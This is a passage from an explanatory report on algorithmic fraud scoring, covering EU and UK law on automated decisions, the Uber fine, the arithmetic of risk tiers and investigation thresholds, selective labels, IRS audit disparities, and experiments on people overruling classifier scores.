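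In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer had a right to know the procedure and principles the credit firm actually applied, in enough detail to understand which personal data it had used and how. Handing over the formula would not be enough, because few people could follow it. The firm could instead say how the result would have changed if the data had been different. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's right.

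An explanation of this kind would have helped the parents whom the Dutch tax office flagged. A parent who learns that her declared childcare hours raised her score can show that the hours are right. But the ruling concerned decisions under Article 22, and an agency whose staff genuinely review each case may owe the person much less.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 of the GDPR. Only one GDPR fine has been larger. The case began with a complaint in France, where a human rights association represented more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

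Between 2018 and 2022 Uber used software to look for driver fraud. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026) reported that the company suspended drivers when the software flagged them for taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare, or for accepting trips without intending to complete them. Both are judgments about the driver's intent, but a closed road or a passenger's change of plan could produce the same detour, and Uber could have found out the reason by asking.

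Uber said that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently closed an account for suspected fraud without human review. The authority treated the suspension before that review as a decision in its own right because, as its deputy chair Monique Verdier said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income."

The authority also found that Uber had used software to permanently close some accounts because of low customer ratings, which Uber denies. The company called the fine disproportionate and said that few drivers were affected, citing 126 in Europe in 2021. That figure covers low ratings, not suspensions for suspected fraud.

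Uber has appealed and has since changed its practices, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). Appeals often reduce fines of this size, so this one may be reduced too. The authority found no human involvement in the suspensions, which made the case easier than one where a clerk approves each flag without being able to test it.

### How the AI Act treats these scores

Enough human involvement takes a decision outside the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act (European Union, 2024), however, regulates AI according to the risk it poses. In the European Commission's reading, a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and its maker cannot avoid that label just by adding a human (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements on accuracy, non-discrimination and human oversight.

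| Purpose of the score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Flagging benefit claims for a caseworker to investigate | High-risk |
| Choosing cases for administrative tax or customs checks | Generally not high-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud, for example at a bank | Exempt from the rule that makes credit scores high-risk |
| Estimating for the police whether a person will commit a crime | High-risk, and illegal if it relies solely on profiling |

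Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that looks for signs of fraud in benefit claims and passes claims to a caseworker is high-risk, even though the caseworker decides, because the flag determines who faces "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal". The Commission therefore counts scrutiny and delay as harms in themselves.

The line between benefits and tax has odd results. The Dutch tax office's childcare model would be high-risk today because the allowance is a benefit. If the same office used a similar model to choose income tax returns for routine audits, that model would probably not be high-risk, even with the same data and the same families. It would become high-risk if the office used it to detect criminal offences. A European version of Medicare's supplier scores would probably not be high-risk either, because the guidelines exclude systems that assess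 companies' claims for reimbursement.

The EU AI Act classes banks' credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) has asked how far the exemption goes. The answer matters most when a bank refuses a loan because of a fraud score, since the score is then used like a credit score. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to the bank whether or not the exemption covers the score.

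Of the EU AI Act's rules, those on policing come closest to the argument from evidence. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts. According to the preamble, people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour".

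The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties would have helped the Dutch officials, who could hardly interpret a score that came without reasons, but they would do less for staff like HMRC's, who had no information that would have justified dropping a case.

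The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. For all the uses in the table, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Public authorities with older systems have until 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The compliance firm Secure Privacy (2026) reported that the Commission would adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026.

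Even then, the Act will give a wrongly flagged person few means of redress beyond a right to an explanation and a right to complain, and the regulator need not investigate the complaint or even answer it (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier 2026, *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*). The right to an explanation is still useful because it covers decisions that a person made on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it applies in cases where Article 22 does not.

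### The British rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets an organisation make most significant decisions by software alone. The organisation must tell the person, let her respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if she asks. The general ban still applies only to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and an organisation judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

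The new law in effect moves human review from before the decision to after it. Uber might have acted lawfully under it if it had suspended drivers and offered them a prompt human review. The change may suit a driver who notices within the hour that he cannot work. It suits benefit claimants less well, because a right to ask for human review helps only those who open the letter and understand it, and many claimants in Michigan never saw their letters. A family can also go weeks without payments before anybody reviews its case. HMRC now gives parents a month to reply before it stops child benefit, which protects them better than the new law requires.

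### Selection as a harm in itself

Under the argument from evidence, an agency can use a score to choose whom to investigate, as long as it investigates before it accuses. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination and racism that the Dutch government set up in 2022, objects even to this use of scores. In *Principes voor profilering* ("Principles for profiling"), it urged the government in May 2026 to stop using data to decide which citizens to check for fraud and crime. It recommended checking people at random instead, or checking everybody.

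The commission mainly argues that profiling is a moral and political choice that governments present as a technical one. The state treats some citizens differently without any concrete suspicion against them, usually with no public debate. The people selected often don't know it, and the law gives them little help if they find out. Dutch equal treatment law mostly does not cover one-sided acts of government, such as picking somebody for an extra check. The main exception is for race in social security, which is why parents in the childcare benefits affair could take their cases to the national human rights institute. Others have to go to an administrative court, which many cannot afford. In March 2026 the government announced that it would start work on extending the law.

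The commission also argues that the same people are selected repeatedly. If inspectors concentrate on one neighbourhood, they will find more offences there, and their records will then seem to justify concentrating on it further. Several agencies may do this at once, and each can judge its own model proportionate while nobody assesses the combined effect on a family. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, has apologised for its checks on students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home, because students with a migration background were more likely to be checked.

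The commission also does not trust agencies to regulate themselves. By March 2026, agencies had entered 1,392 algorithms in the government's public register and classed 38 of them as high-risk. An agency has an incentive to choose the lower risk class because it brings fewer obligations.

The NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) and the local government site Gemeente.nu both described the proposal as a halt until safeguards exist, but the commission would prefer profiling not to return. If the government insists on bringing it back, the commission wants it to prove beforehand that profiling is necessary and proportionate and does not discriminate. *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026), a motion put to parliament in June, called on the government to carry out the recommendations. The Dutch government (2026) has told parliament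 that it will respond when it replies to the commission's final report.

Random checks trouble more honest people than the model does for each case they uncover. In the table of invented suppliers, the model led investigators to 280 honest suppliers and 120 dishonest ones, while random checks would have reached about 5,880 honest suppliers before finding 120 dishonest ones. But an agency with a fixed number of staff would make the same number of checks as before, so it would trouble somewhat more honest people and find far less fraud. The main drawback of the commission's proposal is therefore undetected fraud, and the amount depends on how good the model is.

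The commission replies that agencies often cannot show that profiling works better than random checks, and that profiling may even encourage cheating by people who know they don't fit the profile. The commission is right to demand evidence. But an untested model may still be much better than chance, and an agency can find out only by making some random checks. The lack of evidence is therefore a reason to include a random control sample in every queue, but not a sufficient reason to abandon the model.

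The number of honest people checked per case found also doesn't show that a model tends to select the same people repeatedly. Whether it is worse to check many people once or a few people repeatedly is a question of fairness that can't be answered from a model's precision. The harm depends largely on what the check involves. A letter asking for one document does little harm, but a review that stops a family's income does harm however the agency chose the family.

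Random selection does not fix a flawed check either. HMRC chose the claimants in its child benefit pilot at random, and the travel records were just as unreliable for families in Northern Ireland. Checking everyone is practical only where each check costs almost nothing, so it is not an option for Medicare claims.

In a proposal to the commission, Carolus Grütters suggested making random selection the default. An agency could depart from it only by showing that random checks were impossible and that its own method did not discriminate. He would write this into the general law on administrative decisions by defining a "selection decision" and attaching safeguards to it. Choosing somebody for a check would then have its own legal status, which might give that person something to challenge. But requiring agencies to show that random checks are impossible is very strict, because most could show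 only that they were wasteful.

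## How tiers trade workload against error

Whether a model is worth using in place of random checks depends on how good it is and where managers draw the lines between its tiers. In an invented example, a benefit agency receives 100,000 claims in a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. A well-calibrated model scores every claim, and managers sort the claims into three tiers.

| Tier | Claims | Fraudulent | Honest | Precision |
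|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 30% |
| Medium | 18,000 | 900 | 17,100 | 5% |
| Low | 80,000 | 500 | 79,500 | 0.6% |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |

If investigators take only the high tier and make no mistakes, they find 600 frauds, or 30 percent of the total, and examine 1,400 honest people. If they also take the medium tier, they examine 20,000 claims and find 1,500 frauds, or 75 percent of the total. Precision drops from 30 percent to 7.5 percent, and the number of honest people they examine rises to 18,500. The agency examines ten times as many claims to find two and a half times as many frauds, and it examines about 13 times as many honest people.

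Most of the fraud lies outside the high tier, even though the model is good. A medium-tier claim is only a sixth as likely to be fraudulent as a high-tier claim, but there are nine times as many medium-tier claims. An agency that investigates only its highest scores can therefore miss most of the fraud even if nothing is wrong with its model.

### From flags to accusations

Suppose the agency skips the investigation and accuses everybody in the high tier. It is right about 600 people and wrongs 1,400.

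Suppose a reviewer examines each of these claims before the agency accuses anyone. She confirms 85 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the honest ones. The agency then accuses 510 guilty people and 70 honest ones. Her review misses 90 fraudulent claims and spares 1,330 honest people. If a second reviewer catches the same share of fraud but wrongly confirms 20 percent of the honest claims, the agency accuses 280 honest people. About one accusation in eight is false with the first reviewer, and more than one in three with the second. Automation bias pushes reviewers toward the second reviewer's error rate.

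In the medium tier, even the careful reviewer accuses more innocent people than guilty ones. She correctly confirms 765 frauds but also wrongly confirms 855 honest claims as fraudulent. Her error rates haven't changed, but the medium tier has 19 honest claims for every fraudulent one. To keep false accusations to one in eight, she could wrongly confirm only about 0.6 percent of the honest claims. So an agency that extends its investigations into a lower tier needs better evidence for each finding as well as more staff.

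### Capacity, cost or a fixed standard

The simplest way to set a cut-off is by capacity. Suppose the invented agency has 20 investigators, and each closes two cases a week for 50 weeks. Together they can handle 2,000 cases a year, so managers rank the claims by score and take the top 2,000. The cut-off is the score of the last claim taken. This keeps the workload within what staff can handle, but a person's chance of being investigated depends on who else has claimed.

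The trade-off between workload and error also depends on when managers rank the cases. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, faced this with the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers through their tax returns. Many claimants file early in the season, and late filers look quite different. The IRS used to select a fixed number of cases from this changing pool but now selects cases as the pool changes, according to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024).

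Under a capacity rule, an agency can find more fraud by hiring investigators or by improving its model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the two in programmes that look for people in need and concludes that better prediction is not always the more important. In the invented agency, 20 more investigators could take another 2,000 claims from the medium tier and find at least 100 more frauds. A model that raised the high tier's precision from 30 to 35 percent would also find 100 more. But a better model adds nothing without investigators, and FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (2026) reports that an IRS official told government auditors the agency might shelve a model for flagging tax returns because it may no longer have staff to do the audits.

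An agency can instead compare the expected savings from an investigation with its cost. If an investigation takes $200 of staff time and uncovering a fraud saves $5,000, the agency should investigate any claim with a score above 4 percent, because the probability of fraud times $5,000 then exceeds $200. The average medium-tier claim, at 5 percent, just qualifies.

This sum leaves out the honest people. Suppose an investigation costs an honest claimant $150 in lost time, worry and late payment. The agency should then investigate only if

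probability × benefit > cost + (1 − probability) × harm to an honest person

and the cut-off rises to about 6.8 percent. The average medium-tier claim no longer qualifies, and it would fail at any figure for an honest person's trouble above about $53. An agency that leaves this term out has in effect set it at zero, which few officials would defend if somebody asked them.

By the same rule, a score can justify an investigation but not an accusation. Suppose a false accusation of fraud does $45,000 of harm in lost income, legal costs and reputation, while a correct one still saves $5,000. The agency should then accuse somebody only if the probability of fraud is above 90 percent, but the average probability for claims in the high tier is 30 percent.

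Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out the general form of this rule and pointed out that acting on something that is probably false can be right. His example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. He assumes that refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and that refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2 percent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should then refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4 percent, but a $50 payment only if it is above about 23 percent.

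Ranking cases by probability alone sends investigators after too many small frauds. The return on an investigation varies widely. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of US earners brings in more than $12, while a dollar spent on people below the median brings in $5. Both returns far exceed $1, so an agency that cared only about revenue would audit many more people in both groups. The IRS audited 0.3 percent of filers for tax year 2021. Sahadi (2026) reported in *What are your chances of being audited* that the agency has since lost more than a quarter of its tax examiners and revenue agents.

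Under a fixed standard, the agency picks a score, such as 20 percent, and investigates every claim that reaches it. People with the same score get the same treatment whether the month is busy or quiet, and the agency can tell the public what the standard is. But managers no longer control the workload. CMS's old rule for high-risk Medicare leads was a fixed standard.

### Why waiting times climb

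When flags arrive faster than investigators can close them, cases wait. They also wait when investigators can keep up on average, because cases don't arrive evenly. The simplest model in queueing theory has one investigator, cases that arrive at random moments, and investigations of varying length. In that model

average time from flag to decision = 1 ÷ (cases she can close per week − cases that arrive per week)

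An investigator in the invented agency can close two cases a week.

| New cases per week | Share of her capacity | Average weeks from flag to decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2.5 |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5 |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10 |
| 1.98 | 99% | 50 |

Cases wait longer as investigators have less free time, because an investigator can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. An investigator with half her time free soon clears a backlog, but one with 5 percent free clears it so slowly that another busy spell usually comes before she has finished.

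Cases move much faster if all 20 investigators share one queue, so that nobody sits idle while a colleague has cases waiting. At 95 percent of capacity, the average time then falls from ten weeks to less than one. It still climbs steeply closer to the limit, to about three weeks at 99 percent and about half a year at 99.9 percent. At exactly 100 percent the formula has no finite answer. The invented agency expects 2,000 high-tier claims and has staff for 2,000, so its backlog tends to keep growing. If the agency lost a quarter of its investigators, as the IRS did, it would fall behind by a further 500 cases every year.

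Putting the riskiest cases first shifts waiting onto people with lower scores, who are the most likely to be honest, without shortening the average wait. This does little harm if nothing happens to them in the meantime. But if the agency stops payments when it flags a case, as HMRC did with child benefit, the people most likely to be innocent go without money the longest. The office could also save time by reviewing each case faster. However, if haste raised the share of honest claims that reviewers wrongly rule against from 5 to 20 percent, the agency would wrong another 210 people a year in the high tier alone.

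### What tiers lose and gain

Sorting scores into tiers discards information. Suppose the invented agency's high tier starts at a score of 15 percent. Claims at 90 percent and 16 percent both fall into it, and an investigator who takes files in order of arrival may well open the 16 percent claim first. A claim at 15.1 percent gets a full investigation while one at 14.9 percent may get none, though no model is accurate enough to tell them apart. Retraining the model or correcting one digit on a form can move a claim across the threshold.

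In return, the agency gets rules that people can follow. A new caseworker can quickly learn what to do with a high-tier claim, and an auditor can check whether she did it. Tiers are also easier to test than individual scores. The agency may have only a few claims scored at 31.7 percent, too few to check whether 31.7 percent of such claims are fraudulent. But it has 2,000 high-tier claims, enough to measure the tier's fraud rate to within about two percentage points.

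Ranking cases within each tier recovers much of the information lost by grouping scores into tiers. It doesn't remove the abrupt change in treatment at the boundary between tiers, which matters most when neighbouring tiers have very different consequences. If two cases differ by 0.2 points, sending a letter in only one of them is tolerable, but freezing payments in only one is hard to justify.

### What the agency cannot see

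Unlike in the example so far, a real agency doesn't know where all 2,000 frauds are. If it investigates only the high tier, it finds 600 frauds among 2,000 claims and learns nothing about the other 1,400 frauds. It can calculate its precision but not the share of fraud it misses.

This is the selective labels problem, which also affects Medicare's models. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, described its core as circular, since the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve. Doctors have known a version of it for decades as verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), when doctors choose which patients receive the definitive test, estimates of a diagnosis's accuracy can be wrong. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples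 in child welfare, policing, financial auditing and social media moderation.

The problem is worse when staff choose cases using information that the model doesn't have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) illustrates this with judges. Suppose that caseworkers in the invented agency open 100 medium-tier files after telephone tips that aren't in the database, and find fraud in 50. A model trained on these files will estimate that half of similar claims are fraudulent, when the real rate is 5 percent.

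Selective labels can also compound from year to year, as the Dutch commission argued about inspectors who concentrate on one neighbourhood. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied the simplest case, a police officer who patrols two areas. Each day she picks an area at random, with odds proportional to the crimes already on record there, and records any crime she comes across. They proved that if her chance of finding a crime is 10 percent in one area and 11 percent in the other, in the long run she will spend all her time in the second. If the two areas have identical crime rates, how she ends up dividing her time depends on luck and on the records she started with, so she never learns that the rates are the same.

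The proof is about the very long run, and with rates as close as 10 and 11 percent the slide is extremely slow. By the same arithmetic, if both areas start with equal records, the first area's records would have to grow about a thousandfold before the officer visited the second twice as often. With rates of 5 and 10 percent, they would only have to double. A system that always sends officers to the top-ranked area, instead of drawing lots, can settle on one area faster. Crimes that residents report enter the records without a patrol, which weakens the loop but doesn't remove it.

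The invented agency has the same feedback loop if it retrains its model each year on the cases the model chose. The two-area proof shows that the agency cannot rely on more data to correct the error, because its own choices determine which data it collects. The proof can't be used to estimate how fast the loop would run in tax and benefit models, which use much more information than a count of past offences.

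### How random cases help

A control sample of cases that no score selected helps with both the missing labels and the feedback loop, because an agency can train its next model on those cases. Similarly, an officer who chose between two areas by tossing a coin would soon learn the crime rate in each.

Suppose the invented agency picks 500 of its 100,000 claims at random and investigates them as thoroughly as the rest. About 10 will be fraudulent, which gives an estimated base rate of 2 percent. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95 percent confidence, is

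1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the rate in the sample and n is the number of reviews. Here it comes to about 1.2 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 0.8 and 3.2 percent. The formula is rough when the sample contains only ten frauds, and an exact calculation gives about 1.0 to 3.6 percent.

These 500 reviews are enough to show that the model beats chance, because the high tier's precision is 30 percent and the overall fraud rate is estimated at only 0.8 to 3.2 percent. The Dutch commission on discrimination complained that agencies often lack such evidence. But the reviews give a much less precise estimate of how much fraud the model misses. The estimated rate corresponds to 800 to 3,200 fraudulent claims, so the 600 frauds in the high tier could be three-quarters of the total or less than a fifth.

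Halving the margin of error would take 2,000 random reviews, the whole office's work for a year. Even 500 take a quarter of the year's work and find about 140 fewer frauds than 500 reviews in the high tier would. Britain's welfare department accepts a similar trade-off by using a control sample for its benefit advances model. A control sample also measures only the fraud that an investigation can detect, and investigators who know which cases are random may not look as hard.

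The IRS selects roughly 15,000 tax returns a year at random and examines them almost line by line, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), whose contributors included IRS staff. The agency uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and to train one of its main selection models. It does not train that model on its ordinary audits, which target suspicious returns.

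Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could both raise money and estimate underpayment across the population. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers and simulated different ways of choosing among them. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment did well on revenue but badly distorted the population estimate. Choosing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the distortion. Their method sorts returns into bands of risk, gives the higher bands a better chance of selection and picks at random within each band. Because the agency knows every return's chance of selection, it can weight the results to represent all taxpayers.

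In the invented agency, managers could split the 500 reviews between 300 medium-tier claims and 200 low-tier claims. Each medium-tier claim then has a 1 in 60 chance of selection, so each fraud found there counts as 60. Reviewers should find about 15, which gives the correct estimate of 900. In the low tier, each fraud found counts as 400 and reviewers should find only one or two, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 400. Henderson and colleagues report the same drawback in their method, whose estimates are right on average but vary more.

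US government guidelines from 2018 asked agencies to estimate their rates of improper payment to within three percentage points. For the EITC, where about a quarter of payments are improper, roughly 800 random audits would be enough if the rate were a simple share of claims. At a base rate of 2 percent, a three-point margin would be useless, because the estimate could not distinguish an agency with no fraud from one with twice the estimated amount.

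Some newer IRS models avoid selective labels in another way, by not using past audit results. They learn how the lines of current tax returns usually relate to one another and look for returns that don't fit. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, recommended feeding examination results back into these models. This is sensible for measuring precision, but audits that a model chose can't show which returns it missed. TIGTA's more serious finding was that the IRS had no process for checking whether the new models did better than the old methods.

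The IRS's usual measure is the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax return. It equals one minus precision if an adjustment to the return counts as the outcome. Audits that find nothing tend to close sooner, so the rate for recent years looks higher than it will once the longer audits finish.

### The outcome decides who is in the queue

The invented agency was looking only for fraud. A real agency has to choose which outcome its model predicts, and two reasonable choices can send different people to investigators. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed this with about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed.

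The IRS does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits. Elzayn and colleagues estimated race from names and neighbourhoods, and checked the method against records in which people had stated their race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The gap was concentrated among people who claimed the EITC, and remained when the researchers compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

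To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed data on underreporting by people the IRS would not have chosen to audit, so they pooled 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained two models on the audits of EITC claimants. One predicted how much a person had overclaimed in credits such as the EITC, and the other predicted all underreported tax, including tax on hidden business income. They then used each model to select the same number of claimants for a simulated audit.

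| How claimants enter the queue | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest predicted underreported tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the outcome reversed the disparity. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, and these mistakes lead to large overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because people can't claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black.

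The average underreported amount was $5,952 among people chosen by the credit model and $10,164 among those chosen by the other model. Precision would not have revealed this difference, because about 89 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second had underreported some tax.

Better prediction would not have closed the gap either. Even if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits, it would have audited 2.31 percent of Black claimants and 1.23 percent of the others. That would remove a little under half of the actual gap. Some of the rest probably comes from errors in the data, since the birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's details. The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, so Elzayn and colleagues could not show directly that its focus on credits caused the disparity, but there is good evidence that it did. Government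 documents describe the main EITC audit programme as a search for people who don't qualify for credits, and the simulated credit model produced almost the same audit rates as the IRS did.

Cost is another reason an agency might prefer to look for overclaimed credits. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, most of which it could audit by post. Based on the study's averages, switching models would add about $310 to the cost of each audit and about $4,200 to the underreported tax it finds. Under a cost rule, the switch would be well worth making. But an agency with a fixed budget could afford only about a tenth as many audits after switching, and would probably find less underreported tax in total.

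The cheapest audits are those in which the taxpayer never answers the letter and the IRS disallows the credit. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers fail to answer more often. If the IRS counts these cases as successes, its precision will look better than it is, because some of these taxpayers are honest and missed a letter.

The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023. The next year it started 86,521 EITC audits instead of 183,607, a cut of 53 percent, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). Halving everyone's audits spares many honest claimants but does not change the ratio between two groups, so the selection has to change as well. The IRS introduced a new scoring model and developed two pilots, one on business expenses, but it set no target for reducing the disparity.

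IRS officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. To check whether they do, the agency has to know how much noncompliance there is among people it would not otherwise audit. It can learn this only from random audits, and Henderson and colleagues reported in 2022 that their number had been falling.

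## Laboratory tests of people overruling a score

In the invented agency, one reviewer wrongly confirmed 5 percent of honest claims and another 20 percent. Laboratory experiments measure error rates like these in real people. The researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can count mistakes in both directions, which an agency can't do for claims nobody investigated. But the subjects have no case file to open, no colleague to ask and no responsibility for what happens next.

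### Judging strangers' plans

People made a lie-detection classifier perform much worse in an experiment reported in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020). The researchers collected 1,640 short statements about people's plans for the coming week. About half of the writers described a real plan, such as going to a brother's wedding, and the others had to pass off somebody else's plan as their own. The researchers trained the classifier on counts of different kinds of words in four-fifths of the statements and kept the rest for testing.

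They then recruited 586 people online to judge five test statements each, with a small bonus for every correct answer. Judges moved a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). The slider started in the middle for one group and at the classifier's score for the other two. One of those two groups could move it anywhere, and the other could move it by at most ten points. About three people from each group rated each statement, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

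| Who decided | Correct | Lies caught | True statements believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to ten points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

The same study also counted how often the judges and the classifier agreed, and by that count the judges who could overrule freely were right 49 percent of the time instead of 51. The classifier was right about 215 of 310 statements, and the judges reversed it on 114 of these, or 53 percent. It was wrong about the other 95, and they reversed it on 51, or 54 percent. They were about as likely to overrule a right answer as a wrong one, so their overrides were no better than random ones. The ten-point limit preserved the classifier's accuracy only because it left people little to decide.

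Agencies and banks often send only the uncertain cases to people, on the theory that human judgment helps most there. Kleinberg and Verschuere found no sign of this. On the 180 statements that the classifier scored between 40 and 60 percent, it was right 62 percent of the time and the free judges 55 percent. On the 27 statements closest to the threshold, the free judges were right 60 percent of the time and the classifier 50 percent, but 27 statements are far too few to show a real difference.

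The judges tended to believe people, and how this affects their accuracy depends on the base rate of lying. If fewer than about 24 percent of people were lying and the rates in the table stayed the same, the free judges would give more correct answers than the classifier. That would be a poor reason to rely on them, since believing everybody would be more accurate still. They accused 25 percent of the liars and 24 percent of the truth-tellers, so at any base rate their accusations gave almost no information about who was lying.

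People do better at other tasks than at lie detection, which is unusually hard. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did somewhat worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and where the AI outperformed people. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone. An agency therefore needs to know how well its investigators do on their own before it can predict how they will do with the score.

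### Fraud analysts and explanations

Two experiments tested professionals on their own kind of work. One involved an online retailer whose model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The retailer approves most purchases scoring below 500, rejects those above 617 and sends the rest to analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three of these analysts on past purchases that had scored between 500 and 617, half of them fraudulent. The analysts worked first from the transaction data alone, then with the score as well, and finally with an added explanation listing the six factors that had moved the score most.

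Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same three analysts but used the real fraud rate in that band, 15 percent. They also let the analysts escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

| What analysts saw | Correct, 50% fraud | Seconds per case | Correct, 15% fraud | Seconds per case |
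|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 58–67 |

The score made the analysts faster in both experiments, but less accurate in the first and more accurate in the second. Analysts who expect fraud to be uncommon will approve most purchases, so they miss many frauds when half the purchases are fraudulent. In the first experiment, they caught only 36 percent of the frauds without the score and 25 percent with it.

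Accuracy is also misleading at the real fraud rate, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85 percent of the time. The error rates are more useful. Of 1,000 purchases in this queue, 150 are frauds and 850 are honest purchases flagged by mistake. The analysts would wrongly reject about 160 of the honest purchases without the score and about 100 with it, and would catch roughly 74 of the frauds either way. The score also saved time. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the revenue lost to wrong decisions and found that the score made no significant difference to it.

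With the score, analysts escalated 2.2 percent of purchases instead of 5.9 percent, and said they were sure of their decision twice as often. A retailer will welcome fewer escalations, but in a benefit office they could be a drawback, because escalating a case often leads someone to telephone the customer and get new evidence.

The explanations slowed the analysts by 6 to 16 seconds a case and did not improve their decisions. As a check, Amarasinghe and colleagues also showed them explanations made of randomly chosen factors or of irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an internet address. The analysts recognised these as poor information, and the genuine explanations made them more confident, but they decided about as well with either kind. So investigators who report that explanations help them may be wrong.

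Only three analysts took part, and they always saw the data first, the score second and the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the gain in speed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a different experiment, on deceptive text, in which all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions. According to the research review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out alone. A list of six weighted factors usually isn't easy to check.

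### Following wrong advice

Psychologists divide automation bias into two errors: acting on a machine's wrong advice, and overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Most of the experiments in this section test the first error, which leads investigators to accuse people whom a score has wrongly flagged.

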